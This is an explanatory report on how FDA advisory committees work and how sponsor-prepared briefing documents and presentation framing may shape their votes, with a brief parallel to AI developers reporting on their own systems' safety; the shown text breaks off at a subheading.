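# Sponsor-prepared evidence before regulatory advisory committees, and its lessons for AI oversight

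## What is an advisory committee, and how much does its advice count?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. It can approve a product, refuse it, change its label, restrict its use or take it off the market. An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts whom the FDA can consult before it decides. The committee meets in public, hears from the company that wants approval (the sponsor) and from the FDA's reviewers, and discusses the evidence. It usually votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

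The sponsor prepares much of what the members read and hear. It ran or paid for the trials, chose how to present them, and has a financial stake in the outcome. AI developers are in a similar position when they report on the safety of their own systems to boards, auditors and regulators.

The FDA began to require approval before sale in 1962 and has used advisory committees systematically since 1972. According to Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, the agency created them to get specialist help, to hear views that its own staff did not represent, such as those of consumers, and to protect itself from criticism by consulting publicly. This protection became more important in the 1990s, after repeated controversies over medicines. The FDA consults committees only when the data make a decision hard or when the drug or disease is controversial.

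### Who sits on a committee

Under federal law, the public must normally be able to attend meetings, and a committee may not consist entirely of full-time government employees. The director of the FDA division that reviews the product usually decides whether to call a meeting. The FDA counts 33 committees, one of which, for medical devices, is divided into 18 specialised panels.

A committee ordinarily has nine standing members, including the chair, who serve terms of up to four years. Most are physicians, statisticians and other scientists, who vote. The industry representative speaks for the whole regulated industry, not one firm, and has no vote according to the FDA's *Advisory Committee Membership Types*. Consumer representatives need ties to a consumer or community organisation. Whether they vote depends on the committee, according to the law firm Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific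 Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026). Patient representatives join for a single meeting when the product concerns their disease.

They are one kind of temporary member. The FDA also invites specialists whose expertise the standing members lack, and these often vote. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the rosters and transcripts of 88 drug meetings and found that temporary members, whom the FDA picks for a particular meeting, filled 658 of the 1,315 voting seats, or about half. The agency screens all voting members for financial ties to the companies concerned, though it can grant waivers.

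### The order of a meeting

The FDA announces a meeting at least 15 days ahead, and members receive written briefing documents from the sponsor, the FDA or both. The meeting usually takes a full day. The sponsor normally speaks first, then FDA reviewers present their own analysis, and members question both sides. Patients, clinicians and others who have registered may then speak at an open public hearing, where members can question them too.

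The committee then turns to the questions the FDA has written for it, usually between two and six. Only members take part in this discussion, though the audience stays in the room. Some questions are only for discussion, while on others each member votes yes, no or abstain. After a vote, the members state their names and votes for the record and can explain their votes if they wish. About a month later the FDA posts the full transcript, which is several hundred pages long.

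Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another. Since 30 July of that year they have voted simultaneously, at first by raising hands and from 2009 by machine. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), which formalized the change, explains that early votes might sway later ones, especially in front of a passionate audience. The guidance also calls for voting questions that are not leading and contain no double negatives, and it bars discussion of a question's meaning during voting. It rejects secret ballots because each opinion should be traceable to the expert who holds it.

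It is unclear how much the old procedure distorted results. Urfalino and Costa counted 38 votes by six drug committees between January 2005 and July 2007, and 17 were unanimous. In an earlier count, for 1998 to 2005, Diana Zuckerman found 27 unanimous votes out of 50. Urfalino and Costa think most of this unanimity was real agreement rather than conformity, since few of the other votes were close. They also point out a side effect of the reform that the FDA did not publicize. Members who voted aloud could qualify a "yes" as they gave it. Now they vote first and explain their reservations later, so a "yes" means the same thing from every member but conveys less of what each one thinks.

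### How often the FDA follows the vote

Researchers have repeatedly compared committee votes with the FDA's later decisions. In the two largest recent studies, the agency followed the vote 78 and 88 per cent of the time. Their findings seem to conflict on whether the FDA or the committee is more cautious when they disagree.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, covered all FDA committees, for devices as well as drugs, from 2008 through 2015. They took one voting question from each of 376 meetings with votes and checked whether the FDA had acted in line with the vote within a year. The FDA had not done so in 83 cases (22 per cent), which are called discordant. It was stricter than its committee in 62 of these cases and more lenient in 21.

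In *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), 12 of the 21 decisions in which the FDA was more lenient than its committee concerned products already on sale. In those cases, the committee had backed a warning, a restriction or a withdrawal, and a year later the FDA had not carried it out. Of the 27 safety votes in the sample, 13 ended in disagreement. Without the safety votes, the FDA was the stricter party in 61 of 70 disagreements. Both patterns make sense if the FDA needs more convincing than its advisers before it does anything new, whether that is an approval or a warning. The paper offers this explanation in a passage quoted in BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees*. It adds that the FDA has more time and other means to reduce its uncertainty, which a committee voting on one afternoon lacks.

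The FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's vote when the vote was close. Members' conflicts of interest, public speakers' statements and media coverage had no detectable association with whether it did so. The findings don't show whether a financial tie changes how a member votes.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021, all of human drug committees. Vote and outcome could be compared for 298 of them, and the FDA acted in line with the vote in 262, or 88 per cent. For first approvals of new drugs, disagreements ran in the opposite direction to the earlier finding, with 20 drugs approved after a negative vote and only five not approved after a positive one.

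The length of follow-up explains most of this. Zhang and colleagues stopped follow-up after a year. Daval and colleagues measured after a year and again on 30 November 2022, and their result reversed between the two dates.

| First approvals of new drugs (Daval and colleagues) | One year after the vote | 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive vote, drug approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
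| Negative vote, drug not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Positive vote, no approval | 22 | 5 |
| Negative vote, approval | 8 | 20 |

(The totals shrink because the later count leaves out votes that a second committee meeting superseded.)

After a year, the FDA looks more cautious than its committees, as it did to Zhang and colleagues. Given more time, it approves nearly every drug its committees supported and a third of those they did not. Many of the late approvals do not mean the FDA dismissed the committee's advice. Among drugs that won approval, the median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one, and new trial results may have arrived in between. But the FDA seldom asked committees to vote again, doing so for only eight drugs in the twelve years. Six of those had first received a negative vote. All eight received a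 positive vote the second time, and the FDA approved them all.

The remaining gap between the two agreement rates probably has to do with the years and products covered. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, almost half of the cases in which the FDA was stricter fell in 2008 and 2009, before the period that Daval and colleagues studied. (AdComm, or adcomm, is the trade's short form for an advisory committee.)

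Chaudhry and colleagues found that the committee and the FDA agreed in 75 of 88 meetings (85 per cent). They also tallied the temporary and permanent members separately. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's later action in 77 meetings and the permanent members' in 71, a difference that could easily be chance. When the temporary members' majority disagreed with the FDA, it favoured keeping or putting the product on the market in 9 of 11 cases, compared with 10 of 17 for permanent members. This difference was statistically significant (P = 0.03), but it rests on very few meetings, and the data cannot show whether temporary members are more lenient because of who they are, because they know the disease better, or because of how the FDA selects them.

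These percentages don't measure how much committees influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues list three explanations for high agreement: the committee persuades the FDA, the committee anticipates what the FDA would have done anyway, or the FDA arranges the meeting to get the advice it wants. Their data fit all three. The FDA has considerable control over meetings, since it decides whether to hold them, invites the temporary members and writes the questions. The wording of questions on the same regulatory choice varied substantially, and Daval and colleagues suggest studying how it affects votes. For example, the question about the cancer drug selinexor was whether approval should wait for the results of a further trial. Members voted 8 to 5 for waiting, and the FDA approved the drug without the results.

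A yes-or-no vote also hides the hesitation members express along with it. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that her method misses this hesitation, which she called a key limitation. The practical meaning of a vote is still fairly clear for a sponsor, since a positive one made approval about nine times as likely at any given moment (a hazard ratio of 9.42).

### Fewer meetings, and a restart in 2026

A committee's advice counts only when the FDA asks for it, and the agency has been asking less often. Daval and colleagues found that drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 55 per cent in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. The cost of preparing a meeting may be one reason for the decline. The pandemic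 may be another, though virtual meetings were easy enough to hold.

The decline sharpened in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year, compared with an annual average of 12 from 2021 to 2024. The FDA went against the vote in three of the seven. It approved two cancer drugs, UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep, after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Jefferies found that the FDA went against 16 per cent of votes from 2020 to 2024. If that rate still held, three or more disagreements in seven would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so the 2025 figures are weak evidence that the FDA's attitude to votes has changed. Jefferies also seems to count more narrowly than Daval and colleagues did (five meetings in 2020 against their 18),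 so its 2025 total is not directly comparable with their older series.

There is much better evidence that the FDA's attitude to meetings changed. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said of committees on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed". He called them redundant and a lot of work for both companies and the agency. He later appeared to retreat from this, but the meetings stopped, which Jefferies attributed largely to a decision to phase them out for individual applications. The FDA had meanwhile tried out expert panels, a looser format that critics found one-sided. The meetings that did take place also had problems. An agency insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a cancer committee session in May, and described the result as chaos.

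After about nine months without a meeting, a committee took up two AstraZeneca cancer treatments around 1 May 2026. The restart coincided with a change of leadership. Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre for vaccines and other biological products, left at the end of April, and Commissioner Marty Makary resigned two weeks later. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said publicly that he wanted more committee meetings. In June a panel unanimously backed Moderna's flu vaccine, which the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In late July, however, a panel of outside experts concluded that Capricor had not proved the benefits of deramiocel, its cell therapy for the heart disease that accompanies Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).

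Rebuilding the committees is slower. A former FDA official told BioSpace that the committee for cell and gene therapies had only four standing members shortly before the Capricor meeting. The agency had until two days before the meeting to name the rest of the panel. On 30 September, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for members, with November deadlines for first consideration.

The FDA's leadership has since changed again. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner acting commissioner to replace Diamantas, who is leaving the agency (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The heads of the two main review centres, Karim Mikhail and Michael Davis, now hold their posts permanently, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*.

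## What does the sponsor put before the committee, and under what rules?

Committee members customarily receive two briefing documents, one from the sponsor and one from the FDA's reviewers. *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), an FDA guidance document, sets the rules for both, and the agency's newer instructions still build on it. The guidance is not legally binding, and "should" in it means only that the FDA recommends something. But it is backed by a statute, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires agencies to make public whatever they give a committee, except material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, such as trade secrets. Much of the guidance's timetable is for deciding which parts of a sponsor's document can be kept secret.

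### The timetable

About 55 business days before the meeting, the FDA tells the sponsor that a committee will consider its product, explains the focus of the meeting, and may suggest what the sponsor's document should cover. A sponsor with nothing to keep confidential must submit the document at least 22 business days before the meeting. A sponsor that claims confidential content must submit both a complete and a redacted version at least 42 business days before, and then negotiates the redactions with the FDA.

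| Business days before the meeting | Sponsor claims nothing confidential | Sponsor claims confidential content |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | FDA notifies the sponsor | FDA notifies the sponsor |
| 42 | | Sponsor submits complete and redacted versions |
| 34 | | FDA accepts or disputes the redactions |
| 28 | | FDA gives its final decision; sponsor may remove material but not add any |
| 22 | Sponsor submits its document | Sponsor submits the final version |
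| 21 to 14 | FDA sends both sides' documents to members, and its own to the sponsor | Same |
| 13 to 9 | Sponsor may object to the release of information in the FDA's document | Same |
| 2 or more | FDA posts the public versions of both documents | Same |

If a sponsor misses its deadline, the FDA does not intend to pass its document on to the committee, so members would read only the agency's side before the meeting.

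Members receive complete copies, with a written warning not to discuss the confidential passages in open session. The public gets redacted versions. The sponsor sees the FDA's document in the form prepared for release and can comment only on whether it discloses confidential information, not on the FDA's assessment. But the sponsor learns the FDA's criticisms about three weeks before the meeting and can build its presentation around them.

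Patients' groups, independent researchers and journalists have far less time to read the briefing document. The FDA (2026) first posted the one for AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant on 28 April 2026, two days before the meeting. Outsiders may send the committee their own written material, but it does not count as briefing material and follows separate rules.

By default, the FDA treats summaries of safety and effectiveness data, trial protocols and statistical analyses as public. Some of this would be confidential earlier in a product's development, but the agency releases it because the committee needs it for an open discussion. Manufacturing processes, supplier names and raw clinical data normally stay secret. Outsiders therefore cannot redo the sponsor's analysis patient by patient from the public document.

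A sponsor that loses an argument over redactions can go to court. The FDA then holds back the disputed information and may postpone the meeting. A sponsor that claims confidentiality also has to finish its draft four weeks earlier, and it should not use the confidential material in its own public presentation.

### What the sponsor may write

The FDA asks sponsors to include only information related to the issue before the committee. It calls misleading or promotional statements inappropriate, such as claims that go beyond a study's conclusions and speculation about clinical or commercial implications that the data do not support. It also tells sponsors to avoid defamatory, irrelevant or intemperate language.

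The FDA enforces these limits lightly. When a drug sponsor's document arrives, the agency checks that it is complete and looks for information that it should not release. The timetable has no step for checking the claims for accuracy or balance before members read them. The FDA reserves the right to act against misleading content, for instance by posting a correction on its website, and its reviewers can answer the sponsor in their own document. A sponsor probably breaks no rules by giving the most prominence to its most favourable accurate result.

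When the FDA posts a sponsor's document, it adds a disclaimer saying that the statements are the sponsor's, that the agency "does not necessarily agree" with them, and that it has made no final determination on the issues. The FDA introduced this wording so that nobody would mistake posting for endorsement. To find out which claims the FDA disputes, readers have to compare the sponsor's document with the FDA's own.

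### One document with two authors

The FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence, which coordinates the agency's work on cancer drugs, has tried to make that comparison easier with a point/counterpoint document. The sponsor and the FDA each write their own sections on every issue, so committee members can read the two positions together and don't have to read the trial design and eligibility criteria twice. According to the FDA's *Project Point/Counterpoint*, the centre first tried the format for a cancer committee meeting on 17 December 2019, and by December 2024 had used it for 13 products or topics at eight meetings.

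That month the FDA (2024) published draft guidance on writing such documents. A sponsor that wants to use the format should say so early, ideally when a committee meeting is first discussed. The FDA sends a blank template within two weeks of deciding that a product will go to the committee. The sponsor fills in its sections and returns them at least eight weeks before the meeting. These sections can run to at most 35 pages, including tables and figures, plus up to 20 pages of appendices. The FDA's reviewers then study the whole application and add their assessment in separate sections, noting where they agree and disagree with the sponsor.

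The FDA does not edit the sponsor's text, even where it thinks the text is wrong, but puts its objections in its own sections. The sponsor cannot see those sections until the document is final, and the two sides exchange no drafts. Either can correct its part afterwards by publishing errata.

*Point/Counterpoint*, from the trade publisher Citeline, described this insistence on separate authorship as an apparent attempt to distance the format from the joint document that the FDA and Biogen had produced for the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. It also reported that Caleb Alexander, a former member of the committee that reviewed such drugs, cited that case when he called joint documents risky. Most FDA drug offices outside oncology seemed likely to keep separate documents.

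The draft guidance does not appear to have become final. The FDA invited comments until 28 February 2025, and its *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*, which has entries up to May 2026, still lists the guidance as a draft. The FDA has nevertheless used the combined format, as in the camizestrant document of April 2026. The errata for that document (FDA, 2026) show how the exchange works in practice.

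AstraZeneca wanted approval for switching patients to camizestrant as soon as a test found an ESR1 mutation, which signals resistance to hormone treatment, and before scans showed the cancer growing. Its part of the document included a figure on how American doctors treat patients with this mutation. The figure's title described the mutation as detected during first-line (initial) therapy. The FDA objected in its section that doctors outside clinical trials test for the mutation after the first treatment has stopped working, rather than repeatedly during it, so the figure described patients at a later stage than the ones AstraZeneca wanted to treat. AstraZeneca corrected the title, and the FDA replaced its objection with a note of agreement.

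AstraZeneca also softened its claim that there was no "established" standard treatment for patients whose cancer had progressed, changing it to no "dominant" one. Both corrections concern how large a gap in current treatment the drug appears to fill. Members could see the FDA's objection next to the sponsor's figure, which is the main advantage of the format. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the committee voted 6 to 3 that the trial had not demonstrated a clinically meaningful benefit. Its reasons went well beyond the figure and included the lack of a survival benefit and doubts about the trial's design.

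### Why some sponsors prefer two documents

The format is formally optional, but Richard Pazdur, who led the oncology centre until he retired at the end of 2025, wanted it to be the default. He told a committee meeting that sponsors who declined to use it should be ready to explain why, according to Citeline's *US FDA Expects Joint AdComm Briefing Document, Oncology Chief Says*.

Nathan Gede's *To Join Or Not To Join* gives the fullest explanation of sponsors' reluctance. Gede is chief operating officer of 3D Communications, a firm that companies pay to prepare them for committee meetings, so he speaks for the sponsors' side. His central complaint is that sponsors do not know what questions they will have to answer. The FDA meets the sponsor midway through its review, but the issues it raises then are often vague and may change. Sponsors typically learn the real issues when they receive the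 FDA's briefing document, 20 days before the committee meets.

This raises three objections. The sponsor must deliver its text a month earlier, so it has less time to learn the FDA's concerns and address them. Page limits prevent it from covering every question that might come up, whereas a separate document can be any length as long as the FDA already has all the data in it. Gede gives the limits as 30 pages and 10 pages of appendices, tighter than those in the draft guidance. Finally, the FDA can reply to the sponsor's arguments, while the sponsor writes "in the dark" and cannot answer the reply before members read it.

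In its 2008 guidance, the FDA warned that documents prepared too far ahead may miss the meeting's main issues because nobody has fully identified them yet, which lends the timing objection some support. But a sponsor that claims confidential content already has to deliver a complete draft 42 business days ahead (slightly more than eight weeks), so the combined format doesn't give it an earlier deadline. The sponsors that lose time are those that would otherwise have submitted a fully public document 22 business days ahead.

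The complaint about replies is weaker than it looks, because a sponsor that submits a separate document also hands in its final text before seeing the FDA's and has to respond at the meeting. The combined format does give the FDA more time to study the sponsor's argument, and it places the FDA's rebuttal directly after the claim, where members are less likely to miss it. This hurts the sponsor but helps the committee. The page limit is harder to judge, because a long document may give members necessary context or bury the weak points, depending on the sponsor.

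Gede proposes that the FDA and sponsors comment on each other's drafts before committee members see them. Gede thinks sponsors would accept earlier deadlines and page limits in return for more openness about the issues. The draft guidance rules out such exchanges. The oncology centre declined Citeline's invitation to respond in writing and advised sponsors with concerns to talk to the division reviewing their product.

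### Rehearsal and hired help

Besides writing the documents, sponsors prepare for the meeting itself. Companies commonly hold mock panels, in which outside experts play the committee and question the company's speakers. They also study other sponsors' meetings. MD+DI's *Preparing for an FDA Advisory Committee Meeting*, a videotape-era trade article for device makers, recommends attending meetings on similar products, because each committee has its own style, and watching recordings of those a company cannot attend.

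Consultants sell help with this work. Gede's firm claims to have prepared more than 300 companies for over 450 advisory committee meetings in 20 years. Daval and colleagues counted 409 meetings across all human drug committees over twelve years. If the firm's figure is right, one consultancy has coached sponsors for a substantial share of all meetings, though its total may include device panels and more than one client at the same meeting. The figure is evidence of demand for coaching, but Gede offers no evidence that coached companies win more votes.

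At the AstraZeneca meeting, the company had five speakers in each of the two sessions, two of them professors at university hospitals or cancer centres. The professors described the disease and the need for new treatment at the beginning and gave a clinical perspective near the end. Company staff presented the trial results in between. In each session, an FDA team leader made brief opening remarks, and then one clinical reviewer gave the agency's main presentation.

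An unnamed senior FDA official complained in Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review* (2026) that committee meetings often rely on "oomph and flash" rather than scientific truth, and that some members do not read the material in advance. He gave no figures, and he was defending the agency at a time when it had stopped holding meetings on drugs.

### How device panels differ

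The FDA already allows much of the exchange for medical devices that Gede wants for drugs. Its *Procedures for Meetings of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2017) keeps the deadlines of the 2008 guidance but adds contact between the FDA and the sponsor. The sponsor can ask for a call or meeting soon after it learns that its device is going to a panel. Between 42 and 22 business days before the panel meeting, the two sides may informally discuss whether the briefing material is accurate, relevant, complete and appropriate. About five business days before the panel meeting, they exchange draft slides.

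The FDA combines the written material into a Panel Pack. The pack contains the agency's own summary and questions, along with the parts of the sponsor's material that the agency has asked for, such as an executive summary, the proposed label and trial protocols. Voting members and the sponsor get the complete pack, while the industry representative gets a redacted one.

The FDA treats new data more strictly than it did under the 2008 guidance. If the sponsor sends significant new analyses between 55 and 22 business days before the meeting, the FDA may postpone the meeting. If it goes ahead, the pack must carry a prominent note that the agency has not reviewed the new material. Anything that arrives later is left out of the pack. A slide with new information should carry a similar warning.

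A device sponsor also has firmer rights. If it asks for a panel on an application for premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices, the FDA must convene one unless a panel has already reviewed substantially the same information. The law gives the sponsor the same opportunity as the government to take part, including time to correct misstatements of fact. Each side generally has 60 minutes to present, or 90 if the matter is complex or the other side has 90. Both may sum up before the vote.

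Panels reviewing premarket approval applications normally vote on three standard questions: whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe for the proposed use, whether there is reasonable assurance that it is effective, and whether its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The FDA asks members who vote no whether a narrower use or other restrictions would change their answer.

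Separate votes can show which questions divide a committee. In September 2026, a panel considered Galleri, a test designed to detect many kinds of cancer early, for people aged 50 and over. *FDA MCGP Panel Vote Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (Kandel, 2026) reports that members were unanimous on safety but divided on effectiveness and on whether the benefits outweighed the risks, though the panel backed the test on the latter question. In the studies, the test detected about a third of the cancers that came to light within 12 months and gave a false alarm in fewer than 1 in 300 people without cancer. A single vote on approval would not have shown that members agreed the risk of harm was low but disagreed about the test's usefulness.

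It is unclear how the exchange of drafts affects the committee's view of the evidence. The exchange may remove factual errors before they mislead anyone, but it may also privately settle disagreements that members would have learned from. The rules do not require the two sides to tell the committee what they changed because of their discussions.

### What panel members think of the material

Alam, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Advisory Panel Members’ Assessment of Premarket Approval Process*, asked voting members of device panels what influenced them. Of 92 eligible members, 64 (70 per cent) gave usable answers. They responded between January and May 2017, a few months before the FDA issued its current device procedures. The timing probably matters little, since the law firm Hogan Lovells (2017) described the final review of slides in the new procedures as existing practice.

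Members rated the documents they read beforehand as the most influential evidence. Of 60 who answered, 50 (83 per cent) called this written information very or extremely influential, compared with 74 per cent for live presentations and 17 per cent for public comments. These answers are hard to reconcile with the official's complaint that members do not read, though members may overstate how carefully they prepare.

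Members also said they gave more weight to the FDA than to the sponsor. About 79 per cent considered the agency's written information important, compared with 22 per cent for the sponsor's. For live presentations the gap was smaller, at 64 against 36 per cent. Members rated the two sides' answers to the panel's questions about equally. Those who had attended more than three meetings were more likely than newer members to call the sponsor's answers very or extremely important (63 against 33 per cent). If the ratings are accurate, a sponsor gains most from preparing for the question session, which mock panels rehearse. However, the comparison by experience rests on small groups, and members may not know what sways their votes.

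Three-quarters of members thought the evidence was often or almost always enough to make them very comfortable with a decision. But about a third (21 of 61) found the information on serious adverse events and on patients who did unusually poorly too superficial. Fewer (12 of 61) thought so about patients who did unusually well, and more (25 of 59) about long-term outcomes. Members judged the material as a whole, so the survey can't separate their views of the sponsor's material from their views of the FDA's.

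Almost 90 per cent of respondents thought a session before the vote without the sponsor, the FDA or the public would help at least a little, mostly because members could speak more clearly and honestly. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that the law on open meetings would probably not allow it. Murad Alam sat on a device panel. He did not answer the survey, but the paper's recommendations would give panel members a larger role.

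Their most common criticism was about decisions sponsors make years before a meeting. Only 28 of 61 members thought pivotal trials, the main studies used to decide on approval, were frequently well designed, and 55 of 62 wanted the FDA to ask for their advice on the design beforehand. By the time a panel reads the briefing documents, the sponsor has chosen the comparison group, the outcomes and the length of follow-up, so members can only judge the resulting evidence.

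## Does the sponsor's framing change votes?

After a trial ends, its sponsor can still frame the results by choosing which accurate facts to show, in what order, in what units and against what comparison. Experiments show that framing changes how people judge a treatment, but no study appears to have isolated the effect of the sponsor's document on an FDA committee's votes. The closest research measures what presenters say at meetings, without separating the sponsor's influence from the FDA's.

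### What a truthful presenter can choose

The trial protocol fixes the main outcome before anyone knows the results. After that, the sponsor can still decide:

- Which endpoint to emphasize. An endpoint is an outcome the trial measures. In cancer trials, progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) usually gives an answer years before overall survival (the time until death). A drug can improve the first without improving the second.
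- Which comparison to draw. A drug may look impressive beside a treatment that is about to fail and ordinary beside the best alternative.
- Which patients to feature. If the drug did especially well in one subgroup, the sponsor can build its case around those patients. But a company that checks 20 subgroups for a useless drug should expect about one to show a "significant" difference by chance.
- Whether to give relative or absolute figures. "A quarter fewer" and "one in 200 fewer" can describe the same result.
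- What comes first. If a document opens with the severity of the disease and the lack of treatments, members may see side effects as a price worth paying.
- What goes in an appendix. A weak result there is public, but members are less likely to read it.

Omitting a result goes beyond framing. The FDA has the trial's data and can describe the same results differently, which also limits the sponsor's freedom to frame them.

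### The same trial described in two ways

Suppose a company gives a heart drug to 5,000 people and a placebo to another 5,000. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Placebo | Drug | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 100 (2.0%) | 75 (1.5%) | 25% fewer | 0.5 percentage points fewer |
| Serious bleeds | 25 (0.5%) | 50 (1.0%) | 100% more | 0.5 percentage points more |

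The company and a critic can both describe the same results truthfully, each using a relative figure for the effect they want to stress and an absolute figure for the other. The company can write that its drug reduces heart attacks by 25 per cent and raises the rate of serious bleeds by half a percentage point, while the critic can write that it doubles serious bleeds and lowers the rate of heart attacks by half a percentage point.

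With the drug, 25 fewer people had a heart attack and 25 more had a serious bleed. That is one heart attack avoided and one extra serious bleed for every 200 people who take it. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a heart attack is compared with a serious bleed, and the company's sentence makes it easy to overlook that question.

The company can also leave out the uncertainty. With these numbers, chance alone would produce a difference in heart attacks at least this large about 6 per cent of the time, which just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. For bleeds, the figure is about 0.4 per cent. The evidence for the harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for the benefit, although the company's sentence suggests the opposite.

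Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 studies of how the presentation of risks affects readers in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a Cochrane review. Health professionals and members of the public found a relative reduction more persuasive than the equivalent absolute one, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, though they understood the two formats about equally well. None of the studies involved policymakers. Committee members also have much more information than a short summary provides. They usually see both kinds of figure and read the FDA's criticism, and they can question the presenters.

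Real trials are rarely as simple as the invented one. AstraZeneca's press release on the breast cancer drug discussed in the previous section, *ETCAMAH® (camizestrant) in combination with a CDK4/6 inhibitor approved in the US*, states that the drug reduced the risk of progression or death by 56 per cent. That figure comes from a hazard ratio of 0.44, which means patients on camizestrant were progressing or dying at 44 per cent of the other group's rate. The release also gives the median time to progression or death, which was 16.0 months with camizestrant and 9.2 months in the other group.

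FDA reviewers also showed the committee the underlying counts, in the slides for Shah (2026), *NDA 220359 Camizestrant FDA Presentation*. By the cutoff date, 45 per cent of patients on camizestrant had progressed or died, compared with 63 per cent of the others. This gap of 18 percentage points sounds much smaller than the 56 per cent from the hazard ratio. The hazard ratio isn't inflated, because unlike the simple percentages it takes account of when patients progressed. But it is easy to misread. Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote* described the result as a 56 per cent jump in progression-free survival, when the median had risen by 74 per cent.

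### What presenters' words tell us

Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, tried to measure how much committees learn from presenters. They collected transcripts and rosters from 361 FDA committee meetings held between January 2007 and March 2020, covering 803 voting questions and 10,390 individual votes. About three-quarters of the questions passed, and 39 per cent were decided unanimously.

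Committee members explain their votes afterwards, so Canen and Iaryczower first used a statistical method to find the words and two-word phrases associated with yes and no votes. "Impress" and "potential benefit" went with yes votes, while "concern" and "not feel" went with no votes. They then divided the presenters' talks and answers into messages of 300 terms and scored each by how favourable its words were.

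The scores feed a model of how a committee makes up its mind. Members don't know whether the product is safe and effective, but they start with some belief about it. Messages about good products score higher on average than messages about bad ones, though the two overlap a great deal. Each message therefore shifts the members' belief according to Bayes' rule:

new log odds = old log odds + ((μA − μB) / ρ²) × (s − (μA + μB) / 2)

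Here s is the message's score, μA and μB are the average scores for products that should and should not win approval, and ρ is the spread of scores around those averages. A score halfway between the averages leaves a member's confidence unchanged. For the cancer committee, the estimates are 0.53 for μA, 0.23 for μB and 0.47 for ρ. A message that scores 0.53 raises a member's confidence in the drug from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent, and ten such messages in a row raise it to nearly 90 per cent.

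After each message, the members decide whether to hear more or stop and vote. Each member needs a certain level of confidence to vote yes, which depends on how she weighs approving a bad product against rejecting a good one. The estimates suggest that 14 of the 15 committees in the study (one of them a group of smaller committees) stop only when every member is ready. The vote is then decided by simple majority.

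Canen and Iaryczower used the model to estimate how often each committee would reach the correct recommendation in a typical case.

| Committees | Estimated chance of a correct recommendation | More common error |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologic, reproductive, antiviral | Above 80% | Neither stands out |
| Devices, cancer, paediatric | Above 80% | Backing products that should fail |
| Gastrointestinal | Above 80% | Turning down products that should pass |
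| Blood, vaccines | 50 to 80% | Turning down products that should pass |
| Psychiatric drugs, pharmacy compounding | 50 to 80% | Backing products that should fail |
| Antimicrobial, endocrine, the group of smaller committees | Below 50% | Backing products that should fail |
| Cardiovascular | Below 50% | Turning down products that should pass |

In these figures, "correct" means correct by the model's estimate, based on the speech scores, of how many products deserved approval. Canen and Iaryczower did not check votes against what later happened to the products.

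The weakest results need particular caution, since a coin toss would be right half the time. In the model, the four lowest-scoring committees do badly because their members lean so far towards yes or no that the evidence seldom changes the outcome. But the accuracy estimates also depend on how many of the products were good. For the endocrine committee, the model's estimate is that about 10 per cent were good, with a standard error of 32 percentage points, while the committee backed 71 per cent of proposals. If more of those products deserved approval, the committee would look much more accurate.

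#### What happens when committees have less time

Canen and Iaryczower then asked what would happen if committees had less time to deliberate. When deliberation was limited to two messages, the chance of a correct recommendation fell by more than 10 percentage points in eight committees. Halving the time also generally made recommendations worse. Letting a simple or two-thirds majority end the discussion had a small, mostly negative effect. Replacing the members with government scientists or with experts from the ten top-ranked research institutions often helped slightly.

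In the model, deliberation means hearing from and questioning presenters, and members learn nothing from one another. The result fits the survey of device panels, in which members said the presenters' answers mattered to them, but it follows partly from the assumption that every message carries some truth about the product. Members know how presenters typically talk about good and bad products, so they allow perfectly for ordinary salesmanship, but they cannot allow for a sponsor that frames its case better than most. If its presenters make a weak drug sound strong, in the model their words count as evidence that the drug is strong.

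#### Sponsor and FDA speakers

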